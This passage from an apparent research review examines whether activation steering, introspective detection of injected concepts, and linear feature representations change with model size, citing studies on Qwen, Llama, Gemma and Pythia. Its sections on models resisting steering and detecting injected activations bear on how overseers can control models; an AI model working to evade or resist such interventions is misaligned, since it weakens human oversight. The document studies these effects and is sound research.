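| Gemma 2 | +21.0 (9B) | +22.9 (27B) |

Steering appears weaker in the largest Qwen and Llama models, but this may be partly because Wu and colleagues searched only six combinations of layer and strength in them, which gave less chance of finding a good one. The weakest strength they tried was c = 0.5, so the search would miss the best strength for any model that works best at 0.25. They therefore left these models out of the trend and used them only to test whether steering still works at all. Including Qwen3 32B in the regression above would change its slope from +0.3 to −0.7 per doubling. Running the 8B and 14B models through the same reduced search would show how much of the drop it explains.

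The large models ran with their weights stored at lower precision, but that doesn't explain the result, since Qwen3 32B gave nearly the same effect at 8 bits (+4.9) and 16 bits (+4.3).

A large change in the log-probability contrast shows that the vector shifts the relative probabilities of words, but not that the model can write a coherent paragraph about Paris at that strength. All the strengths in the reduced search were above 0.35, where the Paris direction had made Llama 3.1 8B repeat one word. The safe range varies by concept, though, and a larger model may stay coherent at higher strengths.

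### A rise in the Pythia models

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) reports that steering improves with size in Pythia, which is better suited than Qwen3 to testing the effect of size because its training was more controlled. Billa tested 23 pairs of opposites or categories, such as hot and cold or Europe and Asia, on five models. For each pair, Billa computed a difference-of-means vector from prompts with the two answers, added it to the model's activations on prompts with the second answer, and measured how much the probability of the first answer increased.

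| | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 24 | 16 | 32 | 32 |
| Concepts classed as steerable, out of 23 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Average increase in probability | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.037 |

The number of steerable concepts nearly doubles and then stays the same from 2.8B to 6.9B. The average effect grows about 3.4-fold from the 160M model to the 6.9B model, but it is slightly larger at 410M than at 6.9B. Nearly all the growth happens between 160M and 410M, so the results fit an unusually poor 160M model better than a gradual improvement with size. The 160M model may do so badly because the smallest Pythia models lose accuracy late in training.

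Billa classes a concept as steerable based on a method called the logit lens, not on steering itself. The logit lens feeds the activations from a middle layer straight into the model's final prediction step, and a concept counts if this gives the right answer in more than 10% of cases at some layer. The lens's accuracy predicts steering well in the larger models, with a rank correlation of 0.86 at both 2.8B and 6.9B. The correlation is only 0.42 at 160M, so the count of steerable concepts is least trustworthy in the model where the trend begins.

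The rise may also reflect the models' ability to answer the prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, the logit lens was right 47% to 95% of the time, depending on the task, on prompts the model answered correctly, but at most 17% of the time on those it got wrong. If the same holds in Pythia, a larger model will have more steerable concepts because it can answer more of the prompts. That would be a real change in ability with size, but it wouldn't show that the larger model responds more strongly to steering on a concept both models handle well.

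Billa added the raw average differences without scaling them to the residual norm. He doesn't report their lengths in Pythia, so we can't tell whether the larger models received a bigger or smaller push relative to their residual norm. Within a single model, Gemma 2 2B, the vector for natural and artificial things had a length of 2.4, and the one for continents had a length of 112.5. Longer vectors also disturbed the model's answers to unrelated prompts more, with a rank correlation of 0.96.

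The choice of layer may add to the problem. Billa steered at every layer and compared concepts by their largest effect, without a held-out test, so a deeper model gets more chances at a high score. The dip at 1B fits this explanation, since that model has fewer layers than the 410M. But depth can't be the full explanation, because the two models with 32 layers do no better than the one with 24. Repeating the experiment with normalised vectors and held-out selection, as Wu and colleagues did for Qwen3, would remove both problems.

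Billa offers a convincing reason why concepts like Paris steer best in late layers. The model's final step is roughly linear, so the effect of adding d depends on which words d promotes when passed through that step alone. In Gemma 2 2B, steering worked well with the continent vector, which ranked its target word third among about 256,000 tokens, but barely worked with the vector for odd and even numbers, which ranked its target more than 13,000 places down.

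A vector made from earlier layers may separate the concepts well without pointing towards the right words. A trained probe told the answers apart with over 93% accuracy at every layer of this model, yet steering in the early layers had no effect. When Billa tried to turn answers about London into answers about Paris, steering at the middle layer also had no effect, but steering at layer 22 of 26 made the model place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris, France". A comparison across model sizes that always steers at the middle layer could therefore miss the effect in every model.

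### Comparing directions of equal length

Matching a vector's length to the residual norm does not show whether its direction matters, because a large enough push in almost any direction might change the answer. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested this in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* using function vectors, which researchers make by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads while a model performs a task.

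In one experiment, researchers gave one Qwen and one Llama model prompts with scrambled examples of a task, so the prompts did not show what the task was. The Qwen task was turning present-tense verbs into the past tense, and the Llama task was translating English into Spanish. The researchers added the function vector to restore the right behaviour, then repeated this with other directions of exactly the same length. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means as much improvement as copying in the activations from a correct prompt at the layer where the vector was added and every later layer.

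In Llama, the effect was specific to the task's own vector, which scored 0.82, while the four comparison directions scored between −0.32 and 0.09. In Qwen, the task's own vector scored 0.54, and three of the comparison directions, including the function vector for a different task, scored slightly higher, at 0.61 to 0.67. Only the random direction was clearly worse, at 0.18.

A random direction is therefore too weak a control. With that control alone, steering would have looked specific in both models, even though several meaningful directions worked about equally well in Qwen. Wu and colleagues used a stricter test by requiring the Tokyo direction to reverse the effect of the Paris direction, which a nonspecific push could not do. They didn't check whether an unrelated direction, such as the one for dolphins, also favoured Paris over Tokyo.

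Shih and colleagues used one task and one layer per model, and the tasks differed, so their results don't compare model sizes or even compare the two families fairly. The results matter here because a trend with scale could hide the same difference. If a small model responded to many directions and a large model responded only to the right one, the small model could appear just as steerable while being harder to control precisely.

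Their vectors were also very long. The one for Qwen was 77 times as long as the typical change in activations between a scrambled and a correct prompt, and the one for Llama was 26 times as long. When Shih and colleagues shortened the vectors to match that typical change, the scores fell to 0.01 and 0.02. Billa's unscaled differences did change answers, but he added them in late layers, while Shih and colleagues used blocks 7 and 8. The vector length needed to change a model's answers seems to depend heavily on the layer where the vector is added.

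### Gemma 2 at 2 and 9 billion parameters

All these experiments measured short answers or word probabilities. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 ways of steering the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B on open-ended instructions. An AI judge gave each reply three scores from 0 to 2, for how clearly it expressed the intended concept, its relevance to the instruction and its fluency. They combined the scores with a harmonic mean, so a reply with a 0 on any of the three scored 0 overall. For each method and model, they kept the steering strength with the best average score, which avoids the problem of using one strength for both sizes.

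The table shows how much some of the methods improved this score over the unsteered model, on 50 concepts in English.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.84 | 1.03 |
| Fixed one-line instruction | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Difference of means, as in CAA | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Direction of one SAE latent | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Trained vector with adjustable strength for each token (S-PSR) | 0.32 | 0.93 |
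| Trained vector with fixed strength (SSV) | 0.36 | 0.06 |

Of the 19 methods that act on activations, 16 scored higher in the 9B model, though several differences were tiny. Scores for the two trained vectors changed in opposite directions, so a study that tested only one of them could have reported either a large rise or a drop to nearly zero.

Most of the methods also acted at layer 20 in both models. Yang and colleagues chose this layer to match earlier work, but it is 77% of the way through the 2B model and only 48% of the way through the 9B. Relative depth therefore changes along with model size, and their effects cannot be separated using these results.

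The prompting results suggest another explanation for the higher scores at 9B. Prompting uses no steering layer or vector, yet the fixed instruction's score rose by 64%, slightly more than the 58% for difference of means. The larger model may be better at working a concept into a relevant, fluent reply, whether the concept is introduced by prompting or by steering.

Side effects were about the same at both sizes, at least for the most effective activation method, which applies trained vectors at every layer. It lowered the average score on eleven measures of language quality, ability and safety by 11% of the scale in the 2B model and 12% in the 9B model, for similar gains in expressing the concept. No activation method made either model express the concept more strongly than the written prompt did without also causing more damage.

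## When a large model notices steering or recovers from it

When steered off topic, Llama 3.3 70B sometimes stops partway through its answer, writes that it has made a mistake and returns to the question, even though the steering is still on. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) found such recoveries in 3.8% of this model's steered responses and in fewer than 1% for each of four smaller models. If the difference comes from size, steering will become less reliable as models grow.

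### Restarts in Llama 3.3 70B

McKenzie and colleagues asked the models 38 everyday questions, such as how to organise a closet or calculate a probability. While a model answered, they added the direction of one SAE latent to its residual stream at every token. They picked latents at random, after excluding those relevant to the question and those with abstract meanings, because abstract latents make it harder to tell that an answer has gone off topic.

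A model can only recover from steering that is strong enough to pull its answer off topic but not so strong that the answer becomes nonsense. The researchers therefore tuned the strength separately for each latent so that the model's first attempt at an answer scored about 30 out of 100 on average. Without steering, the models averaged 88 to 92.

An AI judge, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each response into attempts wherever the model explicitly restarted, and scored each attempt on how well it answered the question and avoided the unrelated topic. A response counted as a recovery if the last attempt scored higher than the first. In one case, the question was about probability and the latent represented body positions. The model began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability, which raised its score from 0 to 75. The second attempt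 still mentioned Snell's law, an irrelevant concept from optics.

The 70B model restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 responses, and about half of these restarts improved the answer. The smaller models restarted in at most 1.2% of responses, and Gemma 2 2B did so five times in 4,948. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained a restart. Four other AI judges also ranked the 70B model first. Steering it with vectors made from Wikipedia articles instead of SAE latents gave a similar recovery rate of 3.6%.

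The recovery rate depends heavily on how the researchers set the steering strength. When they used the same strength for every latent, the 70B model's recovery rate peaked at 1.0%. That figure is based on only about 226 responses at each strength, but it suggests that a less careful calibration would have made the largest model look much like the others.

### What sets off a restart

A model might restart because it detects something wrong in its activations, or because it reads the off-topic text it has just written. To separate the two, McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered 70B model the openings of off-topic responses as the start of its own answer. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the opening, and about 95% of the restarts improved the answer. When the model was steered and given no opening, it restarted in only 2% to 3% of cases on the same questions,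 and about half of those restarts improved the answer. This rate is below 7.4% because the test left out questions on which the model had corrected itself early. Off-topic text is therefore enough to cause a restart, even if the model has no special access to its activations.

It is harder to explain why the model mostly stays on topic after a restart, with the steering still active. Models' tendency to continue in line with recent text could be part of the reason. The researchers tested this on 447 recoveries by scoring three kinds of steered text for relevance. Text with nothing before it scored 8.7. Text that followed an on-topic passage of the same length as the model's own correction scored 30.4. The model's actual text after the restart scored 54.5. Recent on-topic text therefore accounts for a little under half of the increase from 8.7 to 54.5.

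The remainder may be partly a selection effect. By definition, the text after the restart in a recovery is better than the text before it, but the text that followed the matched passages wasn't selected for being better. McKenzie and colleagues also point out that a passage correcting a specific mistake may be a stronger cue than a general on-topic passage. Some internal resistance to steering remains possible, but the experiment doesn't establish it.

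### Latents and prompts that change the rate

To look for an internal cause, the researchers compared the 70B model's activations on responses paired with the right question and with the wrong one. They found 26 latents that activated differently in the two cases. Clamping these to zero during steering cut restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% of responses and recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. Clamping random latents with similar activity did not reduce either rate.

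The 26 latents therefore contribute to restarts, but three quarters of restarts remain without them. The group is also mixed, since about half were no more active on mismatched responses than on matched ones, and one is labeled as being about acknowledgments sections in academic writing. Clamping all 26 on 20 new questions lowered the recovery rate from 5.0% to 3.8%, but that is a drop of only three recoveries, from 12 to 9, with about 240 responses in each condition.

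McKenzie and colleagues got a much larger effect by prompting models to stop and get back on track if they noticed any drift off topic. In the 70B model, restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7% and recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%. The instruction had more effect in larger models, which could mean that they are better at monitoring themselves. The researchers caution, however, that smaller models may just be less likely to write phrases such as "wait, that's not right".

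Training can change that inclination. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on artificial examples in which the assistant goes off topic, says so and starts again. The more of these examples the training data contained, the more often the model restarted under steering, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed flat.

### How much of the gap comes from size

The five models differed in much besides their number of parameters.

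| Model | Steering layer (depth) | Layers after it | SAE trained on | Recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33 (41%) | 47 | Chat model, layer 50 | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19 (59%) | 13 | Chat model, layer 19 | Under 1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 22 (48%) | 24 | Base model, layer 22 | Under 1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 26 (62%) | 16 | Base model, layer 26 | Under 1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16 (62%) | 10 | Base model, layer 16 | Under 1% |

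Gemma 2 is the only family here with three sizes, and its recovery rate stays below 1% from 2B to 27B. The two Llama models come from different releases, so they differ in training as well as size. Recovery might appear somewhere between 27 and 70 billion parameters, or it might be specific to Llama 3.3 70B. We can't tell which from these results because only one model is larger than 27B, and McKenzie and colleagues say they cannot separate scale from architecture and training.

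The choice of layer may also have favoured the 70B model. Its SAE describes activations at layer 50, but the researchers added the directions at layer 33 because this gave clearer recoveries. They suspect that steering earlier leaves more layers in which the model can correct the disturbance. The 70B model had 47 layers left after the steering point, while Llama 3.1 8B had 13. Recovery rates for the 70B model at a depth of about 60% would show how much the choice of layer matters.

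The count also excludes silent recovery, in which a model drifts back to the question without announcing it. Smaller models could be doing this just as often. The calibration would help to hide it, because a model that silently returns to the topic gets a higher score for its first attempt, and the procedure then steers it harder until the average falls to 30. The researchers tried a second AI judge that looked for gradual recovery, and its scores also suggested more recovery in larger models of the same family. But a human gave an average of only 3.3 to responses that the judge had rated 8 or more out of 10, so the researchers did not use the judge's scores for their main results.

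A useful check would be to give unsteered Llama 3.1 8B the same off-topic openings that the 70B model received. If the 8B model seldom restarted after those either, its low restart rate under steering would mostly reflect a weaker tendency to correct itself in writing.

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a forum post, predicts from this result that steering will fail in newer models before long, since Llama 3.3 70B dates from December 2024 and was not a leading model even then. The post calls for better experiments on larger models. Those would be worthwhile, but a higher recovery rate in newer models would not by itself be an effect of scale. Many newer models were trained in step-by-step reasoning, and explicit self-correction is common after such training. Restarts also can't explain why CAA weakened at 70B in Llama 2, since that test scored only a single answer letter.

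### Reporting an injected concept

Another way to test whether models notice steering is to ask them before they have written anything that could reveal it. Jack Lindsey did this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He told a model that he could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. He added a vector for a concept on some trials and nothing on others. With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time.

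These were the most capable models he tested, and they generally did best, but he describes the trends across models as complex and sensitive to post-training. McKenzie and colleagues cite his work as showing that introspection increases with scale. However, the models' parameter counts, like Claude 3.5 Haiku's, are not public.

Researchers have since repeated the test on open models. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-Coder 32B only while it processed a fixed first exchange. They then switched the steering off and asked the model about the injection, which it could detect only from the activations it had stored for the earlier tokens. When they simply asked, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without one. When they first gave the model a document explaining how transformers could have access to their earlier states,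 the probabilities rose to 39.9% and 0.8%.

The signal is weaker in the model's written answers than in its later intermediate layers. Under the logit lens, the probability of "yes" after an injection came close to 100% around layer 60 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last few layers.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues repeated the test on two larger models. Accuracy in the table is the average of the "yes" rate on injected trials and the "no" rate on the others, so 50% is chance. The last column shows, in bits, how well the model could pick the injected concept from a list of nine under its best prompt. Chance is 0 and a perfect score is 3.17.

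| Model | Accuracy without the document | Accuracy with it | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 50.1% | 69.6% | 1.66 bits |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 55% | 88.6% | 1.19 bits |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2% | 37.9% | 0.92 bits |

From 32B to 72B, the Qwen models got better at detecting injections but worse at identifying them. The 32B model is a specialised coding model, and the researchers steered it at twice the strength, so this comparison is a weak test of the effect of size. The document reduced Llama's accuracy because the model then reported an injection on 97% of the trials that had none. Llama is the best of the three models without the document and the worst with it, so one prompt is a poor basis for ranking them.

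In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B could both detect injected steering vectors, and that under several prompts neither model reported an injection when there was none. Qwen detected more injections and coped better with a rigid answer format. The researchers consider this consistent with introspection being more robust in larger models. But the models come from different developers, and Qwen3 235B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 22 billion parameters per token.

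### Detection without identification

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models can detect an injection without identifying the injected concept. They injected 821 concepts into Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Detection peaked at 53.9% in Qwen and 31.7% in Llama, but the models both detected the injection and named the right concept in at most 13.9% and 12.9% of trials, respectively, at any layer. Llama has more total parameters but had the lower peak detection rate, though this too is a comparison between model families.

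The wrong answers suggest that the models lacked even partial access to the injected concept, since partial access should have led to related mistakes. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. Lederman and Mahowald also placed the concept's name in the model's earlier reply, for example "Bread." in place of "Ok." This improved identification more than detection at every layer, which suggests that the two depend on different processes.

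Macar and colleagues found support for this inside Gemma 3 27B. Features soon after the injection layer respond to disturbances in many different directions, and they suppress later features that make the model answer "no" by default. Naming the concept depends mostly on other mechanisms in later layers, where steering can promote a concept's word directly.

Some reports of an injection may be correct only by chance. At layer 30 and the highest strength, Qwen also reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of trials, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it reported injections into another model as often as into itself. Lederman and Mahowald still find a real effect at layers such as 30, because Qwen claimed an injection into itself more often than it agreed with any of the false statements. They found no false reports without steering,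 but they ran only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. Zero false reports in 30 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%.

### Unusual activations or unusual input

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) questions whether correctly detecting an injection shows introspection. In Lindsey's test, every trial with an injection is also unusual, so a model could succeed by reacting to anything irregular. The paper adds trials with no injection, in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with some concept.

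Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had distinguished injections from ordinary trials, but they often reported an injection when the prompt had been manipulated instead. Gemma 3 27B reported an injection on 48.5% of these prompt-manipulation trials, compared with 10.9% of real injections. The models still failed to tell the two apart when the researchers offered "prompt manipulation" as a third answer. With one wording, Llama 3.1 70B classified real injections as injections 40.2% of the time and as prompt manipulation 37.6% of the time.

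The choice of layer may have made this harder. Singh and colleagues searched layers throughout each model and kept the one with the most accurate detection, which for Llama 3.1 70B was layer 2 of 80. A change so close to the input may resemble a change to the prompt. The researchers accept that a model could have some access to its own state without knowing what caused it, but they claim that the original test can't establish introspection. So a detection rate that rose with model size might show only that larger models are better at spotting irregularities.

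The prompt also affects whether a model appears able to detect injections at all. Singh and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 72B almost never reported an injection, even when there was one. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found that this model detected injections poorly when the prompt contained no document, but its accuracy was 79% to 94% after any of their documents, including one about growing vegetables on a balcony.

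### Trends within one family

Within a model family, the trend with size is clearest on simpler tasks. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found that injections into Llama 3.1 8B made it more likely to answer "yes" to any question, including questions about impossible things. The study therefore asked the model instead which of several sentences contained an injection and which of two injections was stronger. The 8B model had some success with these questions, but only for injections in early layers.

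*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tested two model families on both tasks, with 1,000 concept vectors for each model. In Llama, accuracy at finding the right sentence rose from no better than chance (20%) at 1B to about 65% at 3B and 88% at 8B. In Gemma 4, accuracy at comparing strengths for abstract concepts was about 85% for the 2B model, 90% for the 4B and 95% for the 26B, which uses only 4 billion parameters per token.

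These are real trends within families, but the models were choosing between fixed answers. Llama 1B may also have failed because it couldn't follow the instructions. One way to test this would be to make one sentence visibly odd and ask the model to find it. This would also show whether larger models are better at finding injections in particular or anything that stands out. The Llama models probably differ in training as well as size. The study lists all three as version 3.2, but Meta's 8B model belongs to version 3.1.

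Singh and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison of open reports of an injected concept by testing two Llama 3.1 models. The 8B model reported an injection on 35.8% of injected trials and 19.6% of ordinary ones, while the 70B model made very few false reports. This is consistent with reports improving with size, but two models can't establish a trend, and neither could reliably distinguish an injection from a manipulated prompt. None of these studies measured open reports at three or more sizes of one model family.

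Post-training can produce a similar change in a model of fixed size. Macar and colleagues tested OLMo 3.1 32B at successive stages of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the model reported an injection 11.5 percentage points less often when there was one than when there wasn't. After direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, it reported an injection 9.8 points more often when there was one, and false reports fell to almost zero.

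Training a model to deny having thoughts can also hide its ability to notice steering. When Macar and colleagues ablated the refusal direction in Gemma 3 27B, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false reports rose from zero to 7.3%. If a developer trains its larger models to make such denials more or less firmly than its smaller ones, that difference could therefore hide an improvement with size or create a false one.

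## Truth, places and single neurons: which features appear, split or concentrate

Most of the features discussed so far change how a chat model responds. Researchers have also compared simpler features across model sizes, such as the language of a text, the location of a city and the truth of a statement. These are easier to compare because a French sentence is French regardless of the model, whereas smaller and larger models may recognise different names.

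### Probes limited to a few neurons

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, an early comparison of this kind, covered more than 100 features in seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It used sparse probes, linear probes limited to at most k neurons in a layer. If a probe with k = 1 does as well as one with k = 256, a single neuron carries the feature. If the score keeps rising with k, the model spreads the feature over many neurons.

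Trying every possible set of k neurons would take far too long, so the researchers trained a probe on many neurons, kept those with the largest weights, and trained again, repeating this until k fell from 256 to 1. They scored each probe on new text by its F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged examples that have the feature) and recall (the share of examples with the feature that the probe flags). For each model, they used the score from the best layer.

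On average, larger models represented features with fewer neurons. The average hides three patterns.

| Features | Change as models grow | Explanation the researchers favour |
|---|---|---|
| Programming languages, facts about people | Fewer neurons needed | Only larger models give these features their own neurons |
| Parts of speech, compound words | Little change | Small models already have these features |
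| Some very simple text features | Smallest models need the fewest | Larger models split them |

The pattern in the top row arises because a model learns features roughly in order of how much each one improves its predictions. A larger model learns more of them, including features that matter less often. For example, the researchers found neurons that each respond to the names of athletes in one sport. When they checked the neurons' average activation on every token in the vocabulary, they found that most responded to the sport in general, and that the supposed ice hockey neuron was closer to a neuron for Canada.

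Their example of splitting is a feature for words in capital letters. A small model may have one neuron for all such words, while a larger one may have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and people shouting on the internet. Suppose each of these three neurons detects a third of the cases without false alarms. The best single neuron then has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3, so its F1 is 2 × (1/3) / (4/3) = 0.5, compared with 1 for the small model's neuron. A probe with k = 3 scores 1 in both models. The larger model would look worse on the single-neuron test because it makes finer distinctions.

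Splitting is a plausible explanation for why some simple features need more neurons in larger models, but the researchers did not trace one neuron in a small model to several in a large one. They suggest a way to tell splitting from other reasons for needing several neurons. If a feature has split, only one of the neurons should be active on any given example.

A larger model is also more likely to contain a neuron that scores well for a feature by luck, because it has more neurons. Pythia 6.9B has 524,288 and Pythia 70M has 12,288. If the neurons' scores for a feature were random draws from the same bell curve, the best would be about 4.7 standard deviations above average in the larger model and 3.9 in the smaller. But this would raise the best score for every feature, and the scores for parts of speech and compound words hardly changed, so luck is unlikely to explain most of the improvement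 for programming languages and facts.

### What one neuron does at different sizes

Models of every size may have a neuron for French, but its influence on the output differs greatly. Setting such a neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% in the 70M model but by only 0.2% in the 6.9B model. This ablation shows that the feature's effect through any one neuron weakens with scale, which a probe would miss because it would still detect the feature.

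The effect shrinks by a factor of 40, and the number of neurons grows by a factor of 43. The larger model may have about 40 times as many neurons that detect French, or it may recognise French in several ways, so that later layers depend little on this neuron. Ablating larger and larger groups of French neurons until the larger model's loss also rose by 8% would show how many neurons are needed to produce the same effect. The near match between 40 and 43 could also be a coincidence, since only two model sizes are reported.

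The researchers had a similar problem with facts. Ablating the neurons that tracked people's gender, occupation and whether they were alive had very little effect on how well Pythia classified these facts. The neurons may only respond to a fact that earlier layers have already retrieved, or other neurons may do the same job.

Neurons for numbers exist across a wider range of model sizes. Wu and colleagues audited 17 models, from 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, and found in each a neuron whose activation tracked the size of a number, with a correlation of 0.68 to 0.98 on new examples. Ranking neurons by linear correlation found only those whose activation steadily rises or falls with the number, but a search that also allowed curves found neurons in every model that peak at some middle value. Among the 30 best neurons in each model, these peaking neurons were common in Llama, Phi and Mistral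 and rare or absent in Qwen, so model family mattered more than size.

Wu and colleagues also show that a search can easily overstate what a single neuron does. In a representative model, the neurons that best distinguished one concept from others did so by about 6 standard deviations on the examples used to choose them, but by only about 2 on new examples. Clamping the most selective neuron damaged the text without introducing the concept, but adding a direction made from the whole layer steered the model.

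### Truth in Llama 2

The sparse probes found no neuron for falsehood in Pythia. They did poorly at distinguishing true from false completions of factual sentences when they used few neurons, and improved up to about 1,024 neurons, where accuracy in the best layer reached 90%. This result is compatible with a single truth direction, because a linear probe measures one direction however many neurons it uses. However, the researchers suspected that their probe had detected something like confusion at an unexpected word.

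*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses datasets designed to separate truth from this kind of surprise. They contain simple statements about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, and which of two numbers is larger, along with versions that add "not", "and" or "or". Negation is useful because it can make the most probable statement false. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, Llama 2 70B gives France the highest probability of any country. Across the negated translations, truth and probability had a correlation of −0.89, so a probe that only detected probable text would get most of them wrong.

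Marks and Tegmark recorded the residual stream at the full stop ending each statement and plotted the two directions of greatest variation. For statements comparing numbers, the results differed at each size of Llama 2. In the 7B model, statements clustered by their wording, such as whether they contained "eighty". In the 13B model, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. In the 70B model, true and false statements of both kinds separated along a common direction. They conclude that small models represent surface properties and that larger ones linearly represent more abstract concepts, potentially including truth.

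This pattern could appear even if models of every size had a truth feature. Suppose the activations have two coordinates. The first is p for true statements and −p for false ones, and the second is 1 if the city and the country belong together and −1 if they don't. Plain statements are at (p, 1) when true and (−p, −1) when false, so a difference-of-means probe points along (p, 1). The true statement "Paris is not in Japan" is at (p, −1), so its probe score is p² − 1. In a model with p = 2, the score is 3, and the probe correctly classifies the statement as true. In a model with p = 0.5, the score is −0.75, and the probe classifies it as false even though this model also has a truth feature.

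Training on plain and negated statements together removes the problem, because the second coordinate averages out and the probe points along (p, 0) for any p. Marks and Tegmark found that training on statements and their opposites improved generalisation. Training on both is therefore a fairer way to test whether a small model has a truth direction.

Depth may explain some of the apparent effect of size. In the 13B model, the directions separating true from false city statements were opposite for plain and negated statements in early layers, at right angles in later layers, and the same in still later ones. The 7B model has 32 layers and the 13B model has 40, so the smaller model may end at an earlier stage of the same progression.

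Probes trained on one topic also generalised better to other topics in larger models. At 13B and 70B, every method that Marks and Tegmark trained on both kinds of number comparison classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly. The translations and comparisons have almost nothing in common except that some are true and some are false, so this is good evidence that each model has a feature shared by both topics.

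### Changing what the model treats as true

Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the directions affect the models' answers. They gave the 13B and 70B models two statements about Spanish words, each labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE", and a third to label. They added the truth direction at the end of the third statement if it was false, and subtracted it if it was true. A score of 0 means the intervention had no effect, and 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it did true ones, or the reverse.

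| Direction trained on | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Both number comparisons | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
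| Probable and improbable text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Logistic regression is the usual way to fit a linear probe, and a study that used only this method would have reported that the effect rises steeply with model size. With difference of means and the city statements, the effect at 70B is about the same as at 13B from true to false, and a quarter smaller from false to true. The best direction for 13B works about as well as the best one for 70B, so the results don't show that truth gains influence with scale.

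The directions from number comparisons do support the claim about abstraction. With either method, they affect labels for Spanish words much more in the 70B model. But Marks and Tegmark ran this test on only two sizes of one family, so a difference in training could also explain the effect.

In the last row, the direction derived from probable and improbable text changed the labels of false statements almost as much as the best truth direction did at 13B, even though it contains no information about facts. Truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 on these translations, so part of the effect may come from making a statement seem more expected. Repeating the test on negated translations would help, because truth and probability are negatively correlated there.

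### Truth cones

Results from other model families suggest that a single direction can control true-or-false answers in models smaller than Llama 2 7B. *From Directions to Cones* (Yu, Bulusu and colleagues, 2025) applied the cone search from the refusal studies to simple statements about cities, chemical elements and animals. The researchers asked each model to answer "Yes" or "No" and counted how often ablating a direction changed a correct answer to a wrong one. For cones with more than one dimension, the table gives the average percentage over directions sampled from the cone.

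| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |

One direction works almost perfectly at every size, while cones of five dimensions work well only in the models with at least 7 billion parameters. Yu and colleagues note that this agrees with the findings on refusal. Both results have the same weakness, since a wider residual stream gives the search more numbers to adjust. The scores also don't rise steadily with size, as Qwen2.5 7B does slightly better than the 14B model.

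A more basic problem is that these directions may not represent truth. The search selected for directions that produced "Yes" when added to a false statement and "No" when ablated from a true one. A direction that only promotes the word "Yes" would pass both tests. Yu and colleagues also got their best results at 60 to 75% of the model's depth and at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. Asking the model whether a statement is false would separate the two possibilities, because the correct answer for a true statement would then be "No". Marks and Tegmark avoided this problem when finding their directions because they trained on statements with no question attached.

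### How a truth direction could form

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that predicting text leads a model to track truth because false statements tend to occur near other false statements, so recognising one helps to predict the next. They looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles. Annotators had labelled about 2.1% of the events in these articles as certainly false, and two events from the same article both had this label about twice as often as chance would predict. This is only indirect support, because the label also covers events that an article correctly reports did not happen.

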